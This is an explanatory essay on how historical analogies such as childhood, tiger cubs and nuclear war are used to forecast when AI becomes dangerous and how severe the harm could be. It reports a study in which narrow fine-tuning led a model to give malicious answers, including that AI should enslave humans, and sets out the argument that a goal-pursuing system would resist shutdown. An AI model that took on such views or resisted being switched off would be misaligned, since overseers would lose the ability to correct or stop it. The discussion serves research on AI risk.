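# Historical analogies for the timeline and severity of AI risk

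## What an analogy must supply to say anything about AI risk

A historical analogy for AI risk compares artificial intelligence with an earlier case, such as a weapon, an invention or a conquest, to draw a conclusion about how soon AI will become dangerous or how much harm it could do. These analogies are common because the events in dispute have not happened. No machine more capable than its makers has caused a disaster, so people can't estimate the risk from past occurrences, as an insurer does with house fires. They rely instead on the historical cases they consider most similar, and they choose different ones.

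Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, which everyone would lose. In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electrification. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace. That would leave time to adapt and give little support to drastic policies based on fear of runaway AI. Both sides have their history right but disagree about which history applies to AI, and further study of nuclear weapons or electrification won't settle that.

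Some of the disagreement is about words. A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches a stated capability or causes a stated harm. *Severity* is how large the harm could be and how probable each size of harm is, so the claim that AI could kill a million people is not an estimate of severity unless it includes a probability. *Powerful AI* means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts in most fields and can act on its own for long periods. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A person can consistently expect powerful AI within three years and also expect that superintelligence will never be built.

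Much of the difference between those two positions depends on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which in turn does better research. Forecasters who extrapolate from a measurement often use the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

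### How the argument works

An analogical argument uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The familiar system is called the source and the other the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might also have inhabitants. Here the Earth is the source, the other planets are the target, and life is the similarity inferred from the shared features.

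*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across two sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. The differences between software and uranium are therefore no objection to comparing AI research to a nuclear chain reaction.

John Maynard Keynes introduced useful terms for describing analogies in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on them in 1966 by setting out the source and target in two columns. The positive analogy is the features both are known to have, and the negative analogy is the known differences between them. The neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target may or may not share, and any feature we infer about the target comes from this group. For AI, the neutral analogy is very large because the systems people worry about most do not exist yet.

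Counting the similarities between two cases can mislead, because some may be irrelevant to the conclusion. John Stuart Mill encouraged such counting by holding that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Peter Achinstein that shows the problem. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

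Paul Bartha's 2010 theory of analogy sets two requirements. There must be a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. An argument that ignores the first requirement might compare AI companies to the Apollo programme, which was expensive, employed thousands of gifted engineers, raced a foreign rival and reached the Moon in eight years. The leading AI companies also spend heavily, employ gifted engineers and race their rivals, so the argument concludes that they will reach superintelligence in eight years. Its premises are roughly true, but money and rivalry alone did not determine how long Apollo took. That also depended on the engineering problems of reaching the Moon, and the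 argument contains no information about the problems that separate present AI from superintelligence.

Bartha's requirements also explain why a closer resemblance can make an argument worse. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the microbes better support the case for life on ancient Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica. A similarity or difference matters only if it bears on the conclusion. A *disanalogy* is therefore a difference between source and target that weakens the conclusion, and even a long list of other differences can be irrelevant.

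An argument can pass all these tests and still support very little. Philosophers distinguish showing that a hypothesis deserves investigation from showing that it has a particular probability. Darwin said his analogy between breeders' selection and natural selection made his hypothesis only very slightly probable, but enough to justify testing it against the facts. Many comparisons in the AI debate are good enough to justify investigating a possibility, but showing that it is probable, or probable by 2030, takes a separate argument.

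### Illustration, reference class and mechanism

People use analogies about AI for at least three purposes, and only some of these can yield a date or a probability.

Analogies are most often used to illustrate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, has likened predicting advanced AI to predicting how octopuses will think before any exist, with only their sea-snail ancestors to study. The comparison explains the difficulty well, but nobody could use it to estimate when advanced AI will arrive or how many people it will kill, and Wiblin does not try to.

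An analogy can also suggest cases for a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate for a new one. Suppose someone records how long each major technology of the last two centuries took to reach half of all households. The median and spread of those times are a first guess for AI. The guess is only as good as the selection of technologies, and it is worthless if they were picked to produce a particular answer.

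Last, an analogy can supply a mechanism, a causal process that works in the source and that we have reason to expect in the target. If each advance in the source sped up the next, and the same feedback operates in AI research, then the source supports a claim about acceleration, even if it is the only such case. A mechanism can be more useful than a large reference class, but it also needs more support, because someone has to show that the process is present in both the source and the target.

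A correlation can be useful even when its mechanism is unknown. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" studied in laboratories, from the colour of its light to its ability to melt metals. He predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract lightning. He had no causal explanation for why the thirteenth should accompany the other twelve, but the correlation was strong, and he proposed an experiment to test the prediction. The equivalent test for slower and milder claims about AI is to wait and measure, but this is a poor test of the claim that AI will kill everyone, because confirmation would come too late to act on.

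Most analogies for AI are not meant to predict when its risks will arise or how severe they will be. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected 55 of them, including "brain", "alien", "stochastic parrot", "slave", "the new electricity" and "nuclear weapons". He grouped them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, or its unintended effects. He also noted what each brings to a policymaker's attention, such as proliferation and races between states for nuclear weapons, or ubiquity and the distribution of gains for electricity. A few imply something about scale, notably the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but none of the 55 includes a date.

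Analogies still influence people's judgments. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, although a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order. In court, the choice of analogy can matter more. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others answered that an image generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would support a finding of fair use. Maas worries about people who adopt one analogy without noticing that others were available, but he does not want to abolish analogies and doubts that anyone could.

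### Should people stop arguing this way?

Some critics would go much further than Maas. They complain that people mistake AI risk analogies for models. When a speaker compares AI to an alien, an engineered virus or a summoned demon, the listener comes away with a detailed picture of how future systems will behave, and the detail makes the picture seem backed by a theory when it isn't. The real similarities are shallow, and the listener has filled in the rest from what he already believes about aliens and demons. This can happen even when the speaker only meant to add colour.

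The critics also object to how people choose their analogies. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has passed on a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but may maul people when grown. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature can turn out dangerous. But using it to argue that AI probably will turn out dangerous assumes the conclusion, since one could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The critics raise the same objection to a more technical comparison. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans don't try to maximise their descendants, so a training process that selects for one goal might produce a mind with another. But one could equally compare training with what a single human learns in a lifetime. To justify preferring evolution, one would have to show that it works more like the training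 of a neural network than lifetime learning does, and the argument would then be about neural networks.

Defenders reply that most analogies are meant to make a narrow point and should be judged by whether that point holds. Physicists explain electromagnetic fields by comparing them with shaking strings, even though fields are not made of string. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is more like an alien or a dog overall, and the chimpanzee analogy is fine as long as Cotra uses it only to say that early good behaviour is weak evidence about later behaviour.

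A more practical reply is to pair analogies instead of banning them, which means presenting one comparison alongside its best rival and explaining where AI falls between them and why. Something like this happened in the conversation about the chimpanzee. Wiblin raised the view that AI is a tool, and Cotra offered Google Maps as an example, then pointed out a difference. Engineers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas nobody writes out a trained model's behaviour in this way. The critics fairly answer that hardly any informed optimist thinks AI is like Google Maps, and pairing works only if the rival is one that an opponent would choose.

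Defenders also doubt that the critics have anything better to offer. Critics ask for detailed arguments about real AI systems, but the systems at issue don't exist yet. And a critic who forecasts by extrapolating current trends is comparing the future with the recent past, which is also an analogy. The defenders have a point, but an extrapolation gives a rate that anyone can check a year later, and the chimpanzee analogy doesn't. The critics also accept comparisons drawn from a reference class, provided that someone has searched for all the relevant cases and not just the convenient ones. So their objection is strong against illustrations used as evidence, but it hardly applies to a well-built reference class or a demonstrated mechanism.

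### How well people forecast by analogy

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the Johnson administration's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Officials argued from Munich and above all from Korea, where American forces had repelled a communist invasion. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu but lost the argument. Khong found that the Korean precedent helped explain why the administration escalated gradually, since its members remembered how China had entered that war. He also found that policymakers tended to pick precedents for their surface resemblance and to keep them despite contrary evidence.

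In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May describe a case closer in form to the AI debate, because people used the precedent to judge both when the harm would come and how severe it would be. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine influenza. Health officials thought of 1918, when influenza killed tens of millions of people, and the Ford administration set out to vaccinate the entire country before winter. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Officials knew that the new virus resembled the 1918 one, but they didn't know whether it would spread beyond the camp, and their conclusion depended on its spreading. Neustadt and May recommend writing down likenesses and differences before anyone discusses what to do, which is close to Hesse's two columns.

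Vietnam and the flu scare both went badly, however, and a collection of failures cannot show how often precedent misleads. Measuring that requires forecasts scored against outcomes. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) collected 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by student novices of the decisions that the parties made in eight real conflicts. The experts, using their unaided judgement, were right 32 percent of the time and the students 29 percent, while random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time, according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

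Green and Armstrong (2007) then tested whether a procedure would help, in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Each expert listed past situations analogous to the conflict in question, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from these entries, so the expert could not recall a precedent and then reason toward a preferred answer. Accuracy rose from 32 to 46 percent. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, it reached 60 percent. Collaboration between experts did not help.

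Later results are less encouraging. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) used structured analogies to forecast the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics, and found an average improvement of only 5.1 percent over unaided judgement. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports a 50 percent gain in accuracy from the same study, but that figure covers structured analogies together with interaction groups, in which experts discuss the problem. The review calls the evidence on such groups mixed. These results suggest that structure helps somewhat, and that the benefit varies a great deal with the problem.

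In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the written reasons behind more than 55,000 geopolitical forecasts from a 2011 to 2015 tournament, then compared the scores with accuracy. Analogy was one of thirteen analytical patterns, and none of those they tested was associated with lower accuracy. Oversimplification was, as was the "inside view", which means reasoning from the particulars of a case without looking at comparable ones. Causal reasoning appeared in 77 percent of the explanations, while statistical reasoning, which includes taking a base rate from a comparison class, appeared in 19 percent. If writers on AI have similar habits, they will often explain why AI is like the atomic bomb but rarely count how often technologies like the bomb led to a particular outcome.

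These findings probably don't carry over very far to AI. The tournament questions stayed open for weeks or months, while forecasts about AI often run to decades. The experts in the 2007 experiment matched their analogies to a set of possible outcomes, and each conflict had plausible precedents of roughly its own kind. The best results came from experts with direct experience of the closest analogy, but almost nobody who now uses the Manhattan Project as an analogy worked on it. Historical analogies for AI would probably do worse than 46 percent on a comparable test. Forecasters do still seem able to follow the same procedure for AI, by using several precedents instead of one, writing down and rating the similarities, and basing the forecast on the precedents' outcomes.

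### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every comparison, from the growing child to the conquistador.

To inform a timeline for AI risk, an analogy needs a starting event and an end event in the historical case, and a reason to think that the interval between them would be similar for AI. The Apollo argument included both events but no such reason. Many analogies provide no timeline, which is not a defect if they are meant to bear only on severity.

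An analogy must supply the range of harm in its historical source. A single catastrophe shows only that harm on that scale is possible there. To support any claim about probability, the analogy must also include cases where the harm was small or did not occur, such as the influenza strains that frightened people but never spread widely among them.

An analogy must identify a mechanism that its source shares with AI. This is Bartha's connection, and the most evocative analogies tend to be weakest here. It should be possible to describe the mechanism without mentioning the source, so an argument about AI that fails once the word "chimpanzee" is removed has not identified one.

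Anyone who uses an analogy to argue about AI risk should also be able to say what evidence would count against it. Someone who expects AI to spread as electricity did should be able to name a speed of adoption that would change their mind, and someone who argues from nuclear war should be able to describe what the world would look like in five years if AI did not pose that kind of danger. How much such an observation should change anyone's mind depends on how much more probable it is under one analogy than under its rival.

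## Childhood: school grades, brain-years and upbringing

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a thinking machine by writing a simple program, which he called a child machine, and then educating it. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* is famous for the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. In its last section, Turing considered how to make a computer that could play the game well. He estimated that about sixty people might finish programming an adult mind in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away, and he thought it might be easier to program a child machine and educate it.

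Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The program would then be short, and he assumed as a first approximation that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. This gives a rough timeline that starts when someone writes a good child program and ends about one childhood later, though Turing couldn't say how many bad programs people would have to try first.

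People still use childhood to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and now also to argue about how dangerous it will be. Most of these arguments depend on whether Turing was right to guess that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with mostly blank pages. If evolution has filled many of the pages before birth, childhood is only the last part of a much longer process, and a machine given the same childhood may turn out quite differently from a person.

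### School grades as a clock

The best-known recent version of the comparison comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, whose *Situational Awareness* matched the company's language models to stages of schooling. He called GPT-2 (2019) a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3 (2020) was like an elementary-school pupil because it could do some basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 (2023) was a smart high-schooler because it beat the vast majority of high-school students on university entrance exams. He argued that another leap of the same size would probably take the models past people with doctorates by the end of 2027, and that they could then do the work of an AI researcher.

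Aschenbrenner measured the leap in *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a company trains a model with ten times the computation, using algorithms that need only a third as much of it for the same result, its effective compute grows thirtyfold. He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year (10^0.5, or roughly 3.2 times), and algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. Together, they increased effective compute about tenfold each year, which would make it about 10,000 times greater after four years.

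His own best guess was about 100,000, because he expected spending on data centres to outpace the trend. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had also outpaced it. Training computation grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, and he credited algorithms with another factor of 10 to 100, for a total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in four years. Some of this growth would be hard to repeat, since OpenAI had gone from a small experiment to an entire data centre in about a year. At a steady tenfold a year, a second leap of the same size would take 4.5 to 6 years and might not finish until 2029.

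A two-year delay hardly matters to someone who expects powerful AI in 2060. Aschenbrenner's growth rate has also held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on an older forecast, gives a later estimate, based on Epoch's data, of 10.7-fold growth a year.

The step from effective compute to school grades is the weaker one. If a preschooler is four and a smart high-schooler is seventeen, the models advanced by the equivalent of thirteen years of childhood in four years, which is why Aschenbrenner put AI progress at roughly three times the pace of child development. Four more years at that pace would bring them to the equivalent of about thirty, the age of many newly qualified scientists. Each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponded to between two and three years of child development, and the forecast requires the next increases to add as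 much. But while effective compute is measured, the ages are one person's impressions of three models, and someone who had thought of GPT-2 as a toddler or a parrot would have drawn a different trend line.

Real people don't develop at a constant rate either. A seventeen-year-old differs from a four-year-old far more than a thirty-year-old differs from a seventeen-year-old, and most thirty-year-olds can't do AI research. Human development also stops at adulthood. Nobody has seen what a person would become after growing at the same rate for another thirty years, so we can't use childhood to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Aschenbrenner relied on recursive self-improvement for that part of his forecast.

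Critics have mostly attacked the high-school stage. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that high-schoolers can drive and that a lawyer could trust one not to invent court cases for a legal brief, though few of them can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model then scored 43 percent and people averaged 84, but the organisation that runs the test has since verified a model score of 98 percent. His objection to putting people and models on a single scale has held up better, since GPT-4 was much better than a typical seventeen-year-old at exams but much worse at noticing when it didn't know the answer.

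Another objection is that a preschooler can learn whatever she turns out to need, such as how to tie her shoes, and partly chooses what to learn next, while GPT-2 could do neither. The researcher at the top of Aschenbrenner's ladder must be able to learn in this way, but no stage in between explains where the ability comes from. Each stage of a child's development also grows out of the one before, whereas OpenAI trained each of its models separately, so the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did not come from the process that takes a child from one grade to the next.

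Aschenbrenner conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". He answered many of the counterexamples by arguing that the models already had most of the raw intelligence but that developers had not yet let them use it. GPT-4 had to answer hard questions without stopping to think and had no long-term memory. He expected developers to fix such handicaps, a process he called "unhobbling", and to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone for weeks. Kannegieter replied that access to tools would not teach a model which tool to use or which information to believe. Models have since become much better at long tasks, which supports Aschenbrenner on this point.

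Part of Aschenbrenner's argument also holds without the comparison to a child. Models have improved fairly steadily with effective compute for more than a decade, and anyone can extrapolate that trend without mentioning school. But the extrapolation doesn't show how much effective compute a system needs to do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner used the next school grade to fill that gap, and without it he can't say when AI will reach that level.

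### One childhood of computation

Four years earlier, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) had estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then estimated when a company could afford that much computation. Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for comparable quantities in biology. The simplest was the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up, which she called the lifetime anchor.

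Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and she allowed about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ operations, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II.

Cotra thought that an artificial system would need far more than this, partly because existing ones learned much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also drew on a comparison in which human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. And babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which developers would have to build into a machine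 or train it to acquire. She therefore multiplied the anchor by 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10²⁷ operations. Her distribution around that median had a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude.

She still doubted the lifetime anchor. If it were right, there was a good chance that somebody could have built a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies had that much money, but none had built one, so she lowered the probability of the smallest amounts of computation. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, this left the lifetime anchor with a median of about 10²⁸ and a weight of only 5 percent in the final forecast. Most of the weight went to estimates that started from the brain's processing power and added the training data a neural network of that size would need.

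| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting from days to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
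| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. The horizon in the table is the time it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that the horizon matters so much because training works by trial and error, and a million attempts at a task that takes a second cost much less than a million attempts at one that takes a month. If a model can learn a long task in short pieces, as when it learns to write an essay by learning to write the next good sentence, training costs less.

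The unadjusted lifetime figure and the evolution figure differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. Both are reasonable estimates of how much computation produced an adult human mind, but the evolution figure includes the computation done by our ancestors. Turing compared a child's brain to a notebook, and choosing between the figures means deciding how much evolution had already written in it. The choice affects the forecast less than the size of the gap suggests, because effective compute growing tenfold each year would close the gap in seventeen years.

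Cotra expected slower growth. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would keep rising until it approached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. From these assumptions, she forecast a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100.

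We can now compare these numbers with the models that companies went on to train. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 run from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or the computation of 8 to 40 human childhoods. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, Epoch estimated about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 childhoods. So the simplest version of the argument, that a machine needs about as much computation as a growing brain, is clearly wrong for current methods.

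Cotra's adjusted version has fared a little better. Grok 4 used only a twentieth of the 10²⁸ operations in her median, but that median assumed 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch's later data suggest, then after five years each operation would achieve as much as about 240 did in 2020. Grok 4 would then count as roughly 10²⁹ operations, ten times the median, but its effects were not comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. This is only weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, because Cotra's distribution allowed for much larger requirements and an average gain in efficiency may not apply to every ability.

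The overall forecast went wrong mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, not because of the lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten reports that she came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she put algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year, and the later estimate was 200 percent. She had relied mainly on one study, which measured how much less computation it took by 2019 to match a 2012 image classifier. That was an easy task by then, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier. She then adjusted that study's rate downwards. She also said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

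The error in the growth rate compounded each year. Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by the researcher Tom Davidson, implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, or about 600-fold over five years. Growth of 10.7-fold a year comes to about 140,000-fold over the same period. When John Crox, who wrote a report card on Davidson's model in 2025, put Epoch's figures into the model, the predicted date moved to 2030. By contrast, keeping only Cotra's most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks of hours to days, barely changes her result.

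This partly vindicates the method, but 2030 is also a forecast. Astral Codex Ten treats that date as a success because it matches what informed people now expect, and they could all be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had objected that some new way of building AI would make these calculations irrelevant. No such change had happened by 2026, though he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Karnofsky pointed out that the method might instead predict AI too early. Even a company that can pay for the computation must find a way to let a model practise the task a huge number of times, and nobody knows how to do that for much of what a scientist does.

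### Upbringing and severity

Neither school grades nor brain-years imply anything about how much harm AI will do. For that, people turn to how children are brought up.

De Kai, a computer scientist who did early work on machine translation, makes the optimistic case in his 2025 book *Raising AI*. He compares today's AI systems to children who learn from the people around them, and asks the public to behave like good parents. Recommendation systems learn from what people click on and share, so people who reward outrage teach the systems to supply more of it. If he is right, most of the harm would come gradually, as society becomes more divided and worse at reasoning together, and people could make it much less severe by changing their habits.

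The comparison with upbringing is a good reminder of who is responsible, but it is less useful for judging how bad things could get. Badly raised people may do anything from being rude to committing murder, but other people of similar ability usually restrain them. An ordinary childhood has no parallel to a company running millions of copies of a badly trained model, all with the same fault.

In interviews in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton compared humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Hinton also put the chance that AI eventually takes control from humans at 10 to 20 percent, but that estimate isn't based on the analogy. The cub illustrates the same point about early good behaviour as Cotra's chimpanzee. It also implies that upbringing has limited power, since a tiger raised by hand still inherits a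 predator's instincts and remains dangerous.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton reversed the roles, making humanity the baby and superintelligence the mother. (Other writers compare humanity to an adolescent.) He said that a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He proposed that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct, but admitted that he didn't know how they could do it.

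Mothers have this instinct because babies whose mothers neglected them usually died. Natural selection acted on that difference for millions of years, and no similar process has acted on AI. A baby's control is also very limited. It can get fed by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. If Hinton's plan worked, people would be safe and well looked after but no longer in charge. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to this framing at the same conference and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Many people would consider a world of contented dependants a catastrophe, even though it would count as a good outcome if severity meant only deaths.

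The usual objection to all these comparisons is that children and tigers inherit drives that training does not supply. Yudkowsky set it out in a 2008 essay, *The Detached Lever Fallacy*. Kind treatment helps to make a child kind because human brains evolved to respond to kindness that way, and it has much less effect on a crocodile. A programmer who copies what parents do without reproducing the machinery inside the child is like someone who pulls a lever off a control panel and expects it to work by itself. The objection also counts against Hinton's tiger cub analogy, since a neural network does not inherit a tiger's hunting instincts.

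The best reply is that training supplies some of what children get from evolution, as well as some of what they get from upbringing. Developers adjust a network until it predicts human writing, which is full of people responding to kindness, cruelty, trust and betrayal. The network can learn those responses without having inherited them. In a 2025 experiment called *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

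The second result is more interesting because the code was the same in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it had changed the model's general behaviour. A child might likewise learn different things from a parent who cheats and a parent who explains how cheats work. This supports De Kai's belief that examples shape character. It is also worrying, because a narrow lesson had wide effects that most developers would not have expected.

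The inference from tigers to AI fails because AI lacks inherited drives, but AI could still be dangerous. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which could produce dispositions that no parent has. Even without a survival instinct, a system pursuing almost any long-term goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal if it isn't running. None of these comparisons can yield a probability, because there is no set of past cases in which a species raised a more capable one.

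### Evidence from actual children

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent decades studying how young children learn. She doubts that AI is growing up at all. In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she described an experiment in which people had to achieve a goal without the usual tool. They might have to draw a circle without a compass, choosing between a ruler, a teapot and a stove. Most people associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 percent of the time, and the language models in the experiment did worse.

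In Gopnik's view, such models are a way of passing on what other people have already discovered, like writing, printing or a library. A child also makes discoveries for herself. A four-year-old who is given a box that lights up when she puts certain blocks on it can work out which blocks matter after a few trials. If Gopnik is right, GPT-4's exam results showed how much high-school knowledge the model could reproduce, but were little evidence of how far it had come towards an adult mind. Improving such models would not give them a scientist's ability to make discoveries, and developers would have to find another way to produce it. This is an argument for longer timelines, although it doesn't supply a date.

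Results from 2023 models are weak evidence about 2026 models, which companies train partly by trial and error. Gopnik's observation that children learn from very little experience is harder to dismiss, since GPT-3 needed a hundred lifetimes of reading to reach a level that Aschenbrenner compared to elementary school. But this inefficiency delays powerful AI only if computation is scarce, and it may not matter to a company that can buy 500 childhoods of computation for one model. It is a more serious problem for skills that a machine can't easily practise, such as running a laboratory or looking after a patient.

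### Abilities that do not grow up together

A single school grade is informative about a child because her abilities develop more or less together. A teacher who knows that a pupil reads like a ten-year-old can make a fair guess at how well she does arithmetic or plans an afternoon. Language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, but a model that reads like a ten-year-old may not do arithmetic or plan like one.

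The most extreme example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could occur. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported that an AI had proved the weaker claim and that human experts had unpacked the proof. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

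A month later, on 20 November, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, reported in "A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis" that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he and the company's model Claude had found together. He released it in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted it.

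The word "claimed" was still appropriate. The checkers confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person must confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Within days of the announcement, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed this. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was nonetheless 98 or 99 percent sure that the proof was correct. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admitted he did not yet fully understand.

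Even with those qualifications, this is far beyond what Aschenbrenner's high-schooler could do, and beyond almost every adult. But it does not mean that the same model can do whatever an average adult can. Understanding AI raises the possibility that systems able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer program can reject a bad step at once and the model can try again, while no such program exists for wedding seating plans.

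Time horizons show some of the same unevenness in ordinary work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, first estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it would complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. Its estimated 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. Most of METR's tasks are in software, where models are strongest.

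Horizons have lengthened quickly since then, and Astral Codex Ten puts those of the leading models of 2026 at close to a full day. But a wide gap between the two horizons means that a model fails at many short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. If only length made tasks hard, a model would succeed at nearly everything below its limit and fail at nearly everything above it, and the two horizons would be close together. A professional who could finish half of all five-hour jobs would probably not fail at a fifth of the half-hour ones.

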